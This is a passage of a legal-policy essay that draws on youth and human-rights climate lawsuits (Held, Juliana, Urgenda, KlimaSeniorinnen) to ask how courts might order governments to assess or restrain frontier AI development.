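In Montana, sixteen people aged between 5 and 22 challenged state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects such as coal mines. They relied on the state constitution, which guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". They won at trial in 2023. In December 2024 the state's Supreme Court agreed, with one dissent, that the constitutional right includes a stable climate, and barred the state from applying the restriction.

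The order in *Held v. Montana* required less of the government than the Dutch order did. Montana's officials had to stop ignoring a danger, but they did not have to cut emissions or refuse any permit. A judge can check whether they have complied by reading an environmental review.

Montana's legislature responded in 2025 with new laws on how agencies should analyse and disclose emissions from large projects. The plaintiffs' lawyers say these laws put "blinders back on state agencies". Thirteen of the original plaintiffs asked the state Supreme Court to rule on the laws directly, arguing that every additional tonne of emissions risks irreversible harm. The judges refused because they saw no emergency that justified bypassing the lower courts, and they noted that the plaintiffs had waited seven months to file (Eggert 2026, *Montana Supreme Court Denies Held Plaintiffs' Bid to Block Laws*).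 The plaintiffs started again in a trial court in January 2026, and a final ruling could take years.

That refusal suggests that an argument about irreversible harm may not persuade a court to expedite an AI case. A claimant would at least need to file within days of the challenged decision and explain what would happen before an ordinary trial could finish.

### The order that federal judges would not write

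In *Juliana v. United States*, filed in 2015, 21 young people claimed a federal constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They asked for a court order requiring the government to prepare a plan for phasing out fossil fuel emissions. In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that at least some of them had shown real injuries and enough evidence that federal policy had contributed to those injuries. They still lost, two to one, because the majority thought courts lacked the constitutional power to order such a plan and supervise it, possibly for decades.

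Judge Staton dissented. She compared the government's conduct to seeing an asteroid approach and deciding to shut down the country's only defences. She thought even a partial court-ordered remedy would help, because a slower disaster would give people more time. The plaintiffs later asked only for a declaration that the government had violated their rights, but the Ninth Circuit ordered that version dismissed too, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

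The young people who challenged President Trump's energy orders had narrowed their request because of *Juliana* but still lost, according to KBZK's *Federal appeals court denies request to revive youth climate lawsuit*. An American asking a federal court to make the president restrain AI would face these rulings and *DeShaney*.

### Could a judge write a workable order about AI?

*Urgenda* set a target that everyone could check, because the Netherlands already reported its emissions every year under international rules. Even so, the judges did not say exactly which emissions counted, and early estimates of the 2020 reduction ranged from 24.5% to 25.4%.

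AI has no comparable measure. Computing power and perplexity are both flawed stand-ins for capability, and nobody can say what level of capability is safe. The Dutch waste tax also shows how a government under a deadline may choose whatever policy improves the measured figure. A government ordered to reduce large training runs on its territory could comply by letting them move to another country, without making anyone safer.

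A court would do better to order steps that a judge can check. For example, it might give the government six months to test every model above a certain size, publish the results, and decide in writing whether each model needs restrictions. A judge does not need to know how dangerous the models are to tell whether officials have done this.

Agreement about the science mattered just as much. The Dutch government accepted that climate change was dangerous, so the judges did not have to choose between rival experts, and the 25% emissions cut they ordered was the lower end of a range that already had international support. Governments have no such range for AI, and the International AI Safety Report does not supply one. A judge could cite the report to support an order to investigate, but an order to halt training would need a finding that the experts have not made.

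Successful claimants also had a text to rely on. Montana's constitution mentions the environment, and TRT World's *Landmark ruling* notes that only a few other states, including Pennsylvania and New York, have anything similar. The Strasbourg judges interpreted a general right in light of the Paris Agreement, in which Switzerland had promised to act. Claimants in an AI case could rely on the right to life, which is broad enough, but there is no treaty in which states have promised to keep AI below a stated level of risk. Mayer observes that most other successful climate cases held a government to its own laws or policies. Getting governments to make specific promises is therefore probably the first step toward enforceable duties on AI.

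A government's willingness to comply may matter more than any of this. The Dutch government was slow, but it closed a power station because of a court order. Germany's parliament amended its climate act within months of the Constitutional Court's 2021 order. By contrast, Swiss politicians declared that they had done enough, and Montana's legislature rewrote the law. The Trump administration, which has authority over most frontier developers, seems unlikely to comply willingly.

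Compliance can depend less on goodwill. In May 2019, in a separate case, the Netherlands' highest administrative court struck down a scheme for approving projects that emit nitrogen. Farmers and builders could not get permits until the government found another way to reduce nitrogen pollution, and by November it had announced a lower daytime speed limit on motorways. The government acted much faster than it had after *Urgenda* because delay hurt people it wanted to help. An AI law that kept new models off the market until officials had assessed them would create similar pressure.

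For a government under court order, one large advantage of AI over climate change is that very few companies are involved. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights explained that its older environmental cases had concerned specific sources of harm, where a government could identify the measures needed and apply them at the source. Greenhouse gases come from farms, homes, cars and factories, none of them especially dangerous alone. In this respect, frontier AI is much more like the Istanbul rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız*. An American government that wanted to obey a court could write to a handful of companies, and the June order to Anthropic took effect within hours.

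The advantage shrinks if restricted work moves elsewhere. According to Mayer, three forecasts suggested that extra emissions in neighbouring countries would cancel half to three quarters of the reductions from closing Dutch coal plants. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, but Chinese open-weight developers are close behind the American leaders. An order against the American government could therefore reach the leading developers quickly, but it would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities for less time than one would expect from the small number of companies.

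### Judges and the work of parliaments

The Swiss government told the Court that its democratic institutions were sufficient to deal with climate change, and that the Court could not act as a supreme court for the environment. It had a good case, since Swiss voters had held a referendum the year before the ruling and approved a law to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Judge Eicke, the lone dissenter on the main issue, thought the majority had created an obligation that the member states had never accepted, and that elected bodies should set climate policy.

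The majority of the judges answered that courts cannot replace legislatures, but that democracy is more than majority rule because governments must obey the law. On this view, judges enforce a legal minimum and leave everything above it to politicians. Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, thinks the Court largely met the objection by declining to set an emissions target. Wewerinke-Singh intervened in the case in support of climate action, but the point is fair, because Switzerland's conduct since the judgment shows that it has kept nearly all of its freedom to choose.

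The same restraint made the judgment easy to resist, because a government that has not been told what result to achieve can declare itself compliant and argue about it for years. Specifying a result, as judges did in the Netherlands, intrudes further on politics but lets everyone see whether the government has obeyed.

Mayer objects, more practically, that judges lack the time and expertise to design climate policy, and that a target alone is a poor substitute for a policy. The Dutch record supports this, but the government did nothing for four of the five years it had, so the objection is a better argument against short deadlines and crude targets than against judicial review altogether.

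Whether the "minimum" reply works for AI depends on where the minimum comes from. The Dutch judges took theirs from a range that scientists and governments had already discussed. A judge who set a maximum capability for AI models would have no such range to draw on and would be making policy, even if the judgment described it more modestly. But requiring a government to find out how dangerous the models are is a minimum, because officials who don't know the risk can't claim to have weighed it against the benefits.

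Elections are also a poor remedy for people who cannot vote, such as foreigners or the many children among the plaintiffs in Montana. But these people did not elect the judges either, and a court that tried to represent everyone affected by AI would soon be weighing the interests of people worldwide. A court is easier to defend when it makes the government consider those people than when it decides on their behalf.

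### The first AI case against a government

The easiest case to bring is probably a challenge to a regulator's refusal to make rules that someone has requested. *Massachusetts v. EPA* began this way, and *Montana PSC sued over climate change* (Juhlin, 2026) reports a new example, in which a coalition sued Montana's utility regulator in October 2026 for rejecting a petition to consider climate change in its decisions. The plaintiffs in such a case don't have to show what the right policy is, because the court only has to examine the regulator's reasons for refusing.

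Campaigners who want frontier AI regulated would have difficulty finding an American agency to petition. No federal agency clearly has the power to license models, so one that received a petition could say that Congress had not given it that power. If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, campaigners could ask the new under secretary for a particular safety rule and sue if the under secretary refused. Until then, a state agency with a relevant statute or constitutional duty might be a better target.

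A human rights complaint could go further but would take longer. The KlimaSeniorinnen waited more than seven years from their first petition to their victory, partly because claimants must normally try their national courts before going to Strasbourg. The Court might not hear a complaint from an AI campaign group. It let the Swiss association sue without showing that any individual member met the strict test for victims, but it refused to extend that exception to associations in the Campania waste case. It had justified the exception by describing climate change as a common concern of humankind that burdens future generations. A lawyer could say the same of an AI catastrophe, but would have no treaty like the Paris Agreement to cite in support.

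The Netherlands may be the most promising place for a rights claim, because Dutch law lets foundations sue in the public interest and Dutch judges already apply the Convention to dangers that threaten everyone. The EU's AI Act limits the rules the Dutch government could add for AI models. But the government licenses exports of advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, which gives it some influence over who can train frontier models. A court would probably hesitate to interfere with export policy, and might more readily order the government to assess the danger.

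No plaintiff in the best-known AI lawsuits has asked a court to order a government to restrain developers. Hunt, the nine states and the San Francisco nonprofits sued companies. Anthropic, xAI and Legion LegalTech sued public authorities, but to get rid of restrictions. Someone may have filed a less publicized petition or complaint asking a government to restrain developers. If so, it could still be an unanswered letter, which is how both *Urgenda* and *KlimaSeniorinnen* began.
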